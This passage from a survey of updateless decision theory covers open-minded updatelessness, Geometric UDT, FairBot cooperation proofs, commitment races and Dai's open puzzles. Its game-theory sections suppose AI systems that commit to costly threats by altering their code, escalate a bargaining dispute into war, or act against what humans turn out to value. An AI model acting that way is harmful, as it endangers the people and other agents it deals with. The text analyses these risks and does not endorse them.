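Both agents therefore act on commitments that they judge by past beliefs, but those beliefs date from different times. Son of EDT has the advantage that it can wait until it knows more. However, it still has to judge when it knows enough, and like Dai's UDT 2, it has to rely on early and unreliable beliefs to do so.

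### Whether an agent has to trust its prior

In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky rejects the view that updateless agents refuse to learn. He describes learning as responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. An agent never needs to stay ignorant, because its policy can specify how to respond to each thing it might find out.

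This is a good answer to part of Wyeth's worry. The agent that began with Mersenne's belief can plan to look for factors and bet according to the result, so its early mistake does no harm in ordinary bets. The mistake loses it money only when its behaviour is linked to what would have happened had the number been prime. In reply to Yudkowsky, Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but an agent must still decide in advance which information to act on, which is the difficulty he sees in policy selection. Acting on more information lets it respond correctly more often but sometimes lets others exploit the agent. A bad prior may also lead the agent to ignore the information that would have shown the prior to be bad.

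Demski's imaginary critic defends the prior by arguing that the agent gives up money on Earth only when its prior contains a reason to, such as the lizards' reward, and that the agent has only its own beliefs on which to base a dismissal of that reason. Levinstein has shown that if an agent uses its present beliefs to rank possible beliefs by how well decisions based on them would turn out, its present beliefs rank first. Demski answers that this applies only to beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own future beliefs.

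The critic then suggests that the agent could treat those better beliefs as one more observation and plan a response to them without changing its prior. An ideal agent could do this, but a real one can't list in advance every set of beliefs it might come to hold, because each set may be at least as large and detailed as its present one.

Demski argues that this is more than a shortage of computing power. He asks what prior we should give a superintelligent UDT agent if we knew exactly what humans want. The critic says we should give it our own, but we can't write ours down. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of them would be catastrophic by the standard of the right one. The machine could work out which is right, and the critic admits that we would want it to do so and then drop the other. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still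 finding out which prior we should endorse. He distinguishes a "prior reason" from a "good reason".

The argument shows that someone unsure of her prior may want to revise it. It also commits Demski to a standard by which some priors are better than others, which strict subjectivists about probability reject. He accepts this and offers a rough example, in which a coin toss is fair if it naturally belongs to a sequence of tosses that seems to settle near half heads and has no other pattern he could exploit.

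### Updating on some facts and not others

An agent can update on some kinds of fact and keep to its prior on others, so with three kinds of fact there are eight possible agents. Some are more updateless than others, but an agent that updates only on coin tosses can't be ranked against one that updates only on calculations. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice, as in the title of Soto's *The lattice of partial updatelessness* (2024).

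One of Soto's readers proposed that the agent update on whatever it calculates but stay updateless about whatever it observes. It would then pay every week if the mugging depended on a coin, but not if it depended on a digit the agent had computed, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader conceded that the agent would lose money in muggings based on mathematics, but expected these to be rare.

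Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that a sharp line separates truths of logic from truths about the world. The reader replied that a designer can define one by specifying a prior over universes and a channel for observations. That seems right for an artificial agent, although the definition would be the designer's choice rather than a discovery about rationality. Soto also objected that rival agents might not exercise the same restraint.

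Infra-Bayesianism leads to a similar division. It is a theory of learning in which an agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and plans for the worst case in each set. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay describes the position as relying on the prior about physics but learning about logic. The commenter holds that no agent can both be perfectly updateless and learn, and compares this with the problem of irreversible mistakes. An agent that is careful about possible traps has to rely on its prior about where they are, so it passes up some opportunities without testing them.

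The formal version requires the agent to have "no regret" instead of requiring it to follow the policy that is best according to the prior. Regret is roughly how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved had it known the relevant facts from the start, and "no regret" means that the average shortfall disappears over time. The commenter believed that this condition implies something like Eventual Learning, but had not proved it.

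### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can be wrong because it gives something the wrong probability or because it leaves something out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) starts from the second kind of mistake. A person may discover a rule of a board game halfway through playing it. She can't update on this in the usual way, because she had assigned the rule no probability at all, not even zero.

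Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent closed-minded if it ignores such discoveries and keeps to its plan. This is dynamically consistent but obviously unwise, and sometimes impossible, for instance if the new rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the beginning, given the concepts it has now, and follows the policy that this revised prior would have favoured. It doesn't condition the revised prior on what it has seen, so it is still updateless.

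They illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before she makes hers. An ordinary predictor foresees her policy and makes his best reply. A "crazy" one always dares. Suppose that when the predictor swerves, Alice always dares. Her policy is then a matter of what she does when he dares, and we can give it these illustrative payoffs:

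| If he dares, Alice will | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 3 (so he swerves) | −5 (they crash) |
| Swerve | 1 (so he dares) | 1 |

If Alice's prior probability for a crazy predictor is q, daring is worth 3 − 8q and swerving is worth 1, so she should dare if q is below 1/4. Suppose instead that it has never occurred to her that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare and expects him to swerve. When he dares, she thinks of the possibility for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she dares as planned, but if she is open-minded, she asks what q should have been. If she decides on 1/2, daring is worth −1, so she swerves. If she decides on 1/10, daring is worth 2.2, so she dares even though she can see that he is daring too.

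An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will settle on 1/2, he deliberately dares so that the idea occurs to her, and she swerves and gets 1 instead of 3. Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a variant that goes back to the old plan whenever revising it would let a predictor exploit the agent this way. With these numbers, an Alice who follows this variant always dares, which is worth −1 by the prior she now thinks she should have had. They prove that no policy can always avoid both problems, and prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable. An agent that endorses its revised prior should agree, because that prior already takes into account how often it will meet each kind of predictor.

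In a comment on Demski's essay, one of them adds that reflecting on how priors should be set can also justify a revision, even if the agent has discovered no new possibility. This would cover the Mersenne case if the agent came to think its early confidence had rested on a bad principle, but not if the agent had reasoned well and been unlucky.

The theory takes the revised prior as given and doesn't explain how to choose it. One popular rule keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed when new ones appear. Several philosophers have rejected this rule because a discovery can itself be evidence about the old possibilities. An agent that is free to decide what its prior "should have been" could also use that freedom to update, for example by treating the tails result as a reason to have given heads a probability below one half.

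### Treating the prior as a bargain

Demski considered another way to limit what an agent gives up for unreal worlds, following a suggestion by Garrabrant and Diffractor. Imagine that the possible worlds negotiate over the agent's policy, so that no world has to accept unlimited losses. He works through an example in which the predictor will ask for $100 five times because of one toss. The agent has $500 whichever way the coin lands, and it picks the number of payments that gives the highest product of its final wealth after heads and after tails:

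| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. The economist John Nash had proposed maximising a product of this kind as a fair way for two bargainers to divide their gains. Here each side's gain is measured from $0, which Demski takes to be what each would have without an agreement.

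### Puppies and rainbows

He turned this idea into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025). The motivating problem is a machine that has to learn what humans value. Its designers have narrowed human values down to rainbows or puppies, with even odds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong product is worth nothing. The machine will find out which they value within three seconds of being switched on. It has four policies:

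| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless machine chooses the first policy, so it learns what humans value without ever updating. This is Yudkowsky's reply at its strongest.

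The reply fails if each hypothesis also concerns what happens in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a term from Diffractor. If humans value puppies in this way, they want puppies even in the world where humans value rainbows. Values can concern a world that isn't real because the real world can contain information about it. Somebody might simulate the other world in detail, or the truths of mathematics might include a description of it. People already have values of this kind if they care about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system of cells that switch on and off, even when no computer is running it.

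If both hypotheses care equally about the two worlds, the figures become:

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |

UDT now recommends making only rainbows, even if the machine learns for certain within three seconds that humans want puppies. A designer could avoid this by giving nosy hypotheses probability zero, but Demski thinks human values may be nosy.

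Geometric UDT begins with a fallback policy b, which is what an updateful agent would do. For each hypothesis h, it compares how good a policy π would be if h were true with how good the fallback would be, and multiplies the differences:

Geometric UDT: choose the π that maximises Π [E(U | π, h) − E(U | b, h)]

The large Π stands for the product over all hypotheses. As one reader noticed, the rule also has to exclude policies that do worse than the fallback. Otherwise, a machine that made neither puppies nor rainbows would score −100 on one hypothesis and −90 on the other, for a product of +9,000.

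In the second table, the fallback yields 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. No policy raises one figure without lowering the other, so Geometric UDT yields the same values. It does better than updating when a trade between the hypotheses can raise both figures. Suppose that in the rainbow-valuing world the machine could make rainbows worth 60 or puppies worth 90, and in the puppy-valuing world it could make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 60. The fallback yields 60 on either hypothesis. Making puppies in the first world and rainbows in the second yields 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. The gains are 40 and 30, and no other policy gives a higher product than their 1,200.

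A policy chosen in this way also has the highest expected utility under some prior, so the agent can still count as updateless. Demski calls that prior "fair" and the agent's own prior "honest". For the second table, the fair prior gives rainbows a weight of 9/19 instead of 1/2, and all four policies then have an expected utility of about 94.7. Another version raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's honest probability, which makes the result depend less on how finely the designer divides the prior into hypotheses.

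The rule fails when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. If the machine considers it possible that humans love rainbows, and also possible that they hate them to exactly the same degree, any gain for one of these hypotheses is a loss for the other. At least one factor is therefore never above zero, so the rule can't rank any improvement above the fallback, even one that doesn't affect this pair and benefits every other hypothesis. Machine learning often produces very broad sets of hypotheses in which every possible goal has its opposite, so no policy benefits some hypotheses without harming others. Demski suggests requiring only that a "winning coalition" of hypotheses benefit, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values.

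One reader thought the machine should always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources than puppies and there is no point in finding out which world is real if neither hypothesis's values depend on it. Demski agreed that this would be right if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies were the best description of what people want. But he had meant that people have true values they don't yet know, and that if those values favor puppies, a universe of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe. The reader answered that this distinction disappears because both hypotheses are nosy. Demski granted that the usual argument for having a machine learn our values assumes they aren't nosy, but maintained that "you know Geometric UDT is better according to your true values", whatever they are.

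His own figures don't support this last claim. If humans turn out to value rainbows, always making rainbows yields 200 and Geometric UDT yields 100. The proposal guarantees that people will be no worse off than with an updateful machine, but in this example the guarantee lowers expected utility by 5 points. Someone who is unsure whether her probabilities deserve any trust has a good reason to accept that loss, but the reader, who takes the probabilities at face value, does not.

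### Which facts an agent may care about

Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) examines more generally what it takes to put an agent into a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe one situation and ask for advice. Demski defines a decision problem as a process that takes in a complete decision procedure, consults it in one or more situations, and produces a world. Such a problem is "calibrated" for an agent if the beliefs the agent has in it match what actually happens to agents like it.

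The smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for agents that follow causal decision theory. They all smoke, so smoking is not evidence that one of them has the lesion, and the statistics they are told to believe are false for them. Demski thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent and then blame it for its choice. In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, a predictor can ask any agent what it would do on seeing a full box.

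UDT gives the best average result in every problem where the agent's beliefs are correct given what it observes, including observations that occur only in a predictor's hypothetical. Demski also describes a stricter kind of calibration, which requires the agent to allow that it may be in such a hypothetical. This stricter kind favours updateful theories. He prefers the first kind because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine concluding that the two are equivalent.

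Even under the first definition, UDT has a disadvantage compared with its rivals because it needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. The problem does supply the agent's present beliefs, which are all that EDT needs (CDT also needs causal information). An updateless agent has to bring its own prior, and no single prior is best in every problem. This disadvantage is small for an agent designed around a prior and large for one whose basic concepts change. Demski suggests that an agent of the second kind could keep a revisable prior alongside its current beliefs, which would make the agent open-minded.

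*Coherent Care* also reinterprets the hypotheses in Geometric UDT as representing what the agent is unsure it should care about. How finely they divide the possible worlds determines how updateful the agent is. If all possible worlds fall under one hypothesis, the agent follows ordinary UDT, and if every world has its own, the agent is fully updateful. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that puts heads and tails under one hypothesis gains $4,950 on average by paying, so it pays. An agent that puts them under separate hypotheses would lose $100 under one of them by paying, so Geometric UDT keeps to the fallback of refusing. Demski now thinks that an agent may reasonably refuse, because it wants utility in the real world and treats how the coin landed as part of the question of what to care about. Such an agent is uncertain how much it should care about each world, whereas Dai had treated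 the prior as a measure of how much an agent does care.

Demski says he hasn't worked out the details, and the theory doesn't yet explain how an agent should divide up its worlds. It also doesn't reproduce his initial reaction that one should pay the returning predictor at first and eventually stop. An agent pays her forever if it groups heads and tails together, and never pays if it separates them. The agent in the five-payment example stops after two payments only because Demski assumed that both sides would have nothing if they failed to agree. If failing to agree meant refusing to pay, each side would keep its $500, and the tails side would have no reason to pay even once.

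## Updateless agents facing other agents

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses inside one agent as if they were bargaining. Real opponents have their own policies and may choose them with the agent's policy in mind. The most encouraging result about such opponents is that two programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they meet only once.

### Cooperation by proof

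In this version of the game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. Writing the program amounts to choosing a policy, with the opponent's code as the observation. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that this cooperation is very fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though comments don't affect how a program runs.

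Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection seems as consistent with their rule as mutual cooperation. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ again stand for "it is provable that".

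1. From the two programs' code, arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. It therefore proves that if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If the single statement "A and B" is provable, then so is each half of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The result depends on which proof the programs search for. If each program instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

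The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, and so do some that use different axioms.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. FairBot passes this test, but the unconditional cooperator doesn't. The test requires stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

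*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several other programs that cooperate with their own copies. One searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, which is close to how an ambient agent reasons. Another, which uses no proofs, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When it plays its own copy, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average, whereas two programs that always simulated each other would never finish.

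These results require each player to see the code that the other will really run. FairBot also needs sound axioms and enough time to search a vast number of proofs, although a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Barasz and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They also note that no program does best against every opponent, because for any given program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

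### Chicken

In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, so they have a clear outcome to coordinate on. Many other games have several reasonable outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. Barasz and colleagues point out that programs modelled on FairBot don't resolve such disagreements.

Chicken is the standard example. These payoffs extend the ones used earlier for Alice and the predictor, with Alice's listed first:

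| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice dares | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

If Alice's policy is to dare whatever Bob does, and Bob knows this, he does best to swerve, so she gets 3 and he gets 1. If Bob is instead the one who dares whatever happens, Alice does best to swerve, and the payoffs are reversed. In both cases, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, so reading each other's code doesn't settle which of them should swerve. If both dare whatever the other does, they crash.

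Suppose Alice gives probability p to Bob having already committed to daring. If he hasn't, he will respond to whatever she does. Committing to daring is then worth 3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p to her. If she stays flexible, she gets 1 when Bob has committed and 2 when he hasn't and both swerve, an average of 2 − p. She should therefore commit if p is below 1/7. If Bob thinks it equally unlikely that she has already committed, he commits too, and they crash.

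Exact copies that follow UDT 1.1 avoid this. Each expects the other to share its policy, so daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth 2. But when the drivers are different, an updateless Alice has to rely on her prior about how Bob's policy depends on hers, and Bob may have a different prior.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalises this to all "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care, for example, whether its present options result from someone else's malicious behaviour. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

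Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on what it has learned about the others when it commits, perhaps just by reasoning about them, and not on clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent that expects others to reason about it has an incentive to become updateless before it has thought much about game theory.

In Kokotajlo's example of how this could end badly, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could gain. Suppose they must divide 100 units of energy, and the second system can use all of it but the first can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky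 solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. Each system demands what its own rule allows and sees the other's demand as bullying, so they go to war.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that although they would all benefit from learning more before committing, each benefits individually from committing earlier. Another objection is that an AI that fell for the argument "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar ones and so be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it. He thinks commitment races might be a serious problem but isn't certain.

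Some people expect superintelligent agents to avoid these races by being updateless. Soto argues against this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He sees a trade-off between learning and avoiding exploitation, which Chicken illustrates. A driver who responds to what she learns can swerve when her opponent is committed to driving straight, but this gives other opponents a reason to commit. Ignoring what she learns would remove that reason, but she would then crash into any opponent who had committed anyway. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose between these policies, and two such agents may choose incompatible ones. Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would fail to coordinate more often.

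One reader replied that commitment races arise from mistakenly treating accurate information about others as dangerous, and that updatelessness fixes this. The reader is right about the information, since an updateless Alice can learn that Bob will dare without having to change her plan. But she still needs a policy for how to respond if he does, and the race is over which policy to have.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting another. Soto accepts that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to us, but doubts that the same reasoning applies to bargaining. His doubt seems reasonable, because a cleverer bargainer may also face cleverer opponents, while an engineering problem doesn't get harder as the engineer gets cleverer.

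Others have looked for a specific remedy. Alice could decide which joint outcome is fair and adopt a policy that treats Bob best if his policy visibly does its part to bring that outcome about. If Bob agrees with her about what is fair, he would then gain nothing by becoming immovable. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent avoid simulating its opponent until it has committed itself. This protects the agent from pressure, but it doesn't stop two drivers from both committing to daring. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

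### Threats that cost the threatener

An updateless agent may carry out a threat that hurts everyone involved, because UDT doesn't require a threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes. Suppose an agent can demand $100 from a stranger, and punishing a refusal would cost the agent $50 and the stranger $1,000. An agent that looks only at present consequences won't punish, because punishing gains it nothing after a refusal. A stranger who understands this will refuse to pay.

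An updateless agent evaluates the policy of punishing every refusal before it makes the demand. If it expects a fraction q of strangers to give in to someone with that policy, the policy is worth 100q − 50(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 1/3. If the agent adopts the policy and then meets a stranger who refuses, it pays $50 to ruin her, for the same reason it pays the counterfactual mugger.

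The stranger may also be updateless and may refuse every threat, as FDT recommends in Schwarz's blackmail case. Her policy deters threateners who foresee it, but it fails against one whose policy doesn't depend on hers. When an agent that always punishes refusals meets one that always refuses, the punisher loses $50 and the refuser loses $1,000, like two drivers who crash because each has resolved to ignore the other.

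Threats that would be damaging to carry out are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that they would be rare among machines. A machine can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and it can make such commitments more credible than a person can. It may also be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. He adds that people do get into damaging fights, especially where nobody keeps order.

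### Copies with different roles

Players can also fail to cooperate without any threats or early commitments. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which someone clones a deterministic agent, tells one copy that it is a guard, and tells the other that it is an inmate. The copies can't communicate. The guard gets one point more than the inmate would in the same position. With the inmate's payoff first, the payoffs are:

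| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under the version of FDT for single acts, the guard chooses the output of its decision function for the input "guard". The output for "inmate" is a separate variable and can be different. The guard therefore treats the inmate's choice as fixed and defects. The inmate does the same, and they get 0 and −1. If the agent had adopted a policy of cooperating in either role, the copies would have got 4 and 3. An agent that knew it was about to be cloned would therefore prefer that policy to following FDT.

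FDT sets one copy's output, and Pearl's surgery cuts the arrows leading into that output. Even if both outputs depend on some shared computation, as a defender might say, the change can't reach the other copy, because FDT doesn't intervene on that computation.

A commenter gave a better defence by quoting a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer FDT to choose whole policies. The post's author agreed that this seems to solve the problem and added a correction. The argument therefore shows that single-act FDT has the fault Dai found in UDT 1.0, and that choosing whole policies repairs both.

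The repair works because the guard and the inmate run the same program. If the inmate ran a different program, the guard could still choose a policy for both roles, but only the guard would follow it.

### Twins that are only similar

Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that real agents are nearly always in this position. No real agent can carry out UDT's full calculation. Each approximates it with its own shortcuts and computing power, so agents that use different approximations run different computations. The argument applies to theories on which agents choose whole policies, so the repair for single-act FDT doesn't resolve the problem.

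In the kind of graph FDT uses, the two approximations have separate nodes, both downstream of the ideal theory. When an agent sets its own node, the other node doesn't change, so the agent defects. An updateless agent that conditions on its policy can still cooperate, because its approximation's recommendation is evidence about what a similar approximation will recommend.

With the payoffs in the earlier dilemma between copies, an agent that conditions does better by cooperating if the other's choice matches its own more than 75% of the time. An agent that uses the graph does better by cooperating only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be running exactly the same computation. Kollin considers an exact match very unlikely, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference creates a second node.

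Kollin considers several ways to rescue the graph. Both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it elsewhere. But they would have to agree exactly on which cases are simple, and an agent with more computing power would probably count more cases as simple. Each agent might instead reason as if it were the ideal theory, on which all the approximations depend. Kollin argues that each would then expect the other, which reasons the same way, to cooperate, and would defect to exploit that cooperation.

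One reader objected that Kollin takes the rules for these graphs too seriously. The reader regards a node as a practical device for modelling what happens when an agent decides, so different agents may draw different graphs. An agent could then use one node for itself and a similar opponent, and cooperate. This would also support Levinstein and Soares's unexplained claim that a close approximation of the agent's algorithm is enough. But FDT would then need a rule for when two programs are similar enough to share a node. If the rule is that one program's choice predicts the other's well, FDT becomes hard to distinguish from conditioning.

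Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two agents may calculate too poorly to notice how similar they are, or their designers may have given them different starting principles. Kollin also accepts that Troll Bridge may favour the causal version, and denies that any neutral measure shows which theory is better. Kollin claims only that someone who wants reliable cooperation with similar opponents has a reason to prefer the evidential version. FairBots avoid the problem by proving what the opponent will do instead of relying on resemblance, but they need the opponent's code.

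### Dai's 2023 list

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) says he isn't sure UDT is even on the right track. He thinks philosophers might have taken more interest in FDT if its proponents had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. Decision theory used to have one major open problem, the dispute between EDT and CDT over Newcomb's problem. Dai lists seven more, several of which concern other agents, and considers most of the seven wide open.

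One problem Dai raises is that commitment races extend into what he calls logical time, the order in which agents work things out about each other. Nobody has made the obvious remedy work, which is to be updateless about the results of calculations as well as about observations. Dai also finds game theory more confusing under UDT than under CDT. An updateless agent does have more to estimate, since the other players' policies may vary with its own.

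Dai calls another puzzle "2TDT-1CDT". A population consists mostly of agents that follow TDT or UDT, with a few causal agents, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 10% are causal and the payoffs are the same as in the dilemma between copies. The UDT agents expect 1.8 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate. The causal agents defect and average 2.8.

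One forum member attributed this to group size. Each group does what is best for its own members, and the smaller group does better in this game. Dai replied that the advantage disappears when the proportions are reversed. If 90% of the population are causal decision theorists, the UDT agents defect too, and everyone gets 1.

Another suggestion was that the UDT agents could threaten to defect against everyone if anybody introduced a causal agent. That threat might deter a designer, but it can't prevent a random mutation. A child born with a mutation that makes him reason causally will do better than his neighbours if he looks like everyone else.

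A third reply compares the causal agent to a rock in a game of Chicken. Any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, so a rock counted as a player that always dares gets 3. Two drivers who follow the same theory from identical positions can average at most 2, whether they both swerve or toss a shared coin to decide who dares. Every theory therefore does worse against itself than a rock does against it, yet we don't conclude that drivers should imitate rocks. Dai answered that CDT, unlike a rock, is a decision theory, and that a causal agent in this population has good reason not to adopt UDT. A UDT agent has no reason to switch either if it expects the others like it to switch too, since they would then all get 1.

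The last of these puzzles, which Dai raises, is how people should reason about the correlations between their own decisions and other people's. An agent that has its source code can treat such a correlation as a well-defined mathematical question, but people can't read their own code. Dai's best guess is that people's decisions have very little logical correlation with each other. If so, people using theories like UDT would act much as they would using CDT, and Dai finds that standard game theory works well enough in practice.
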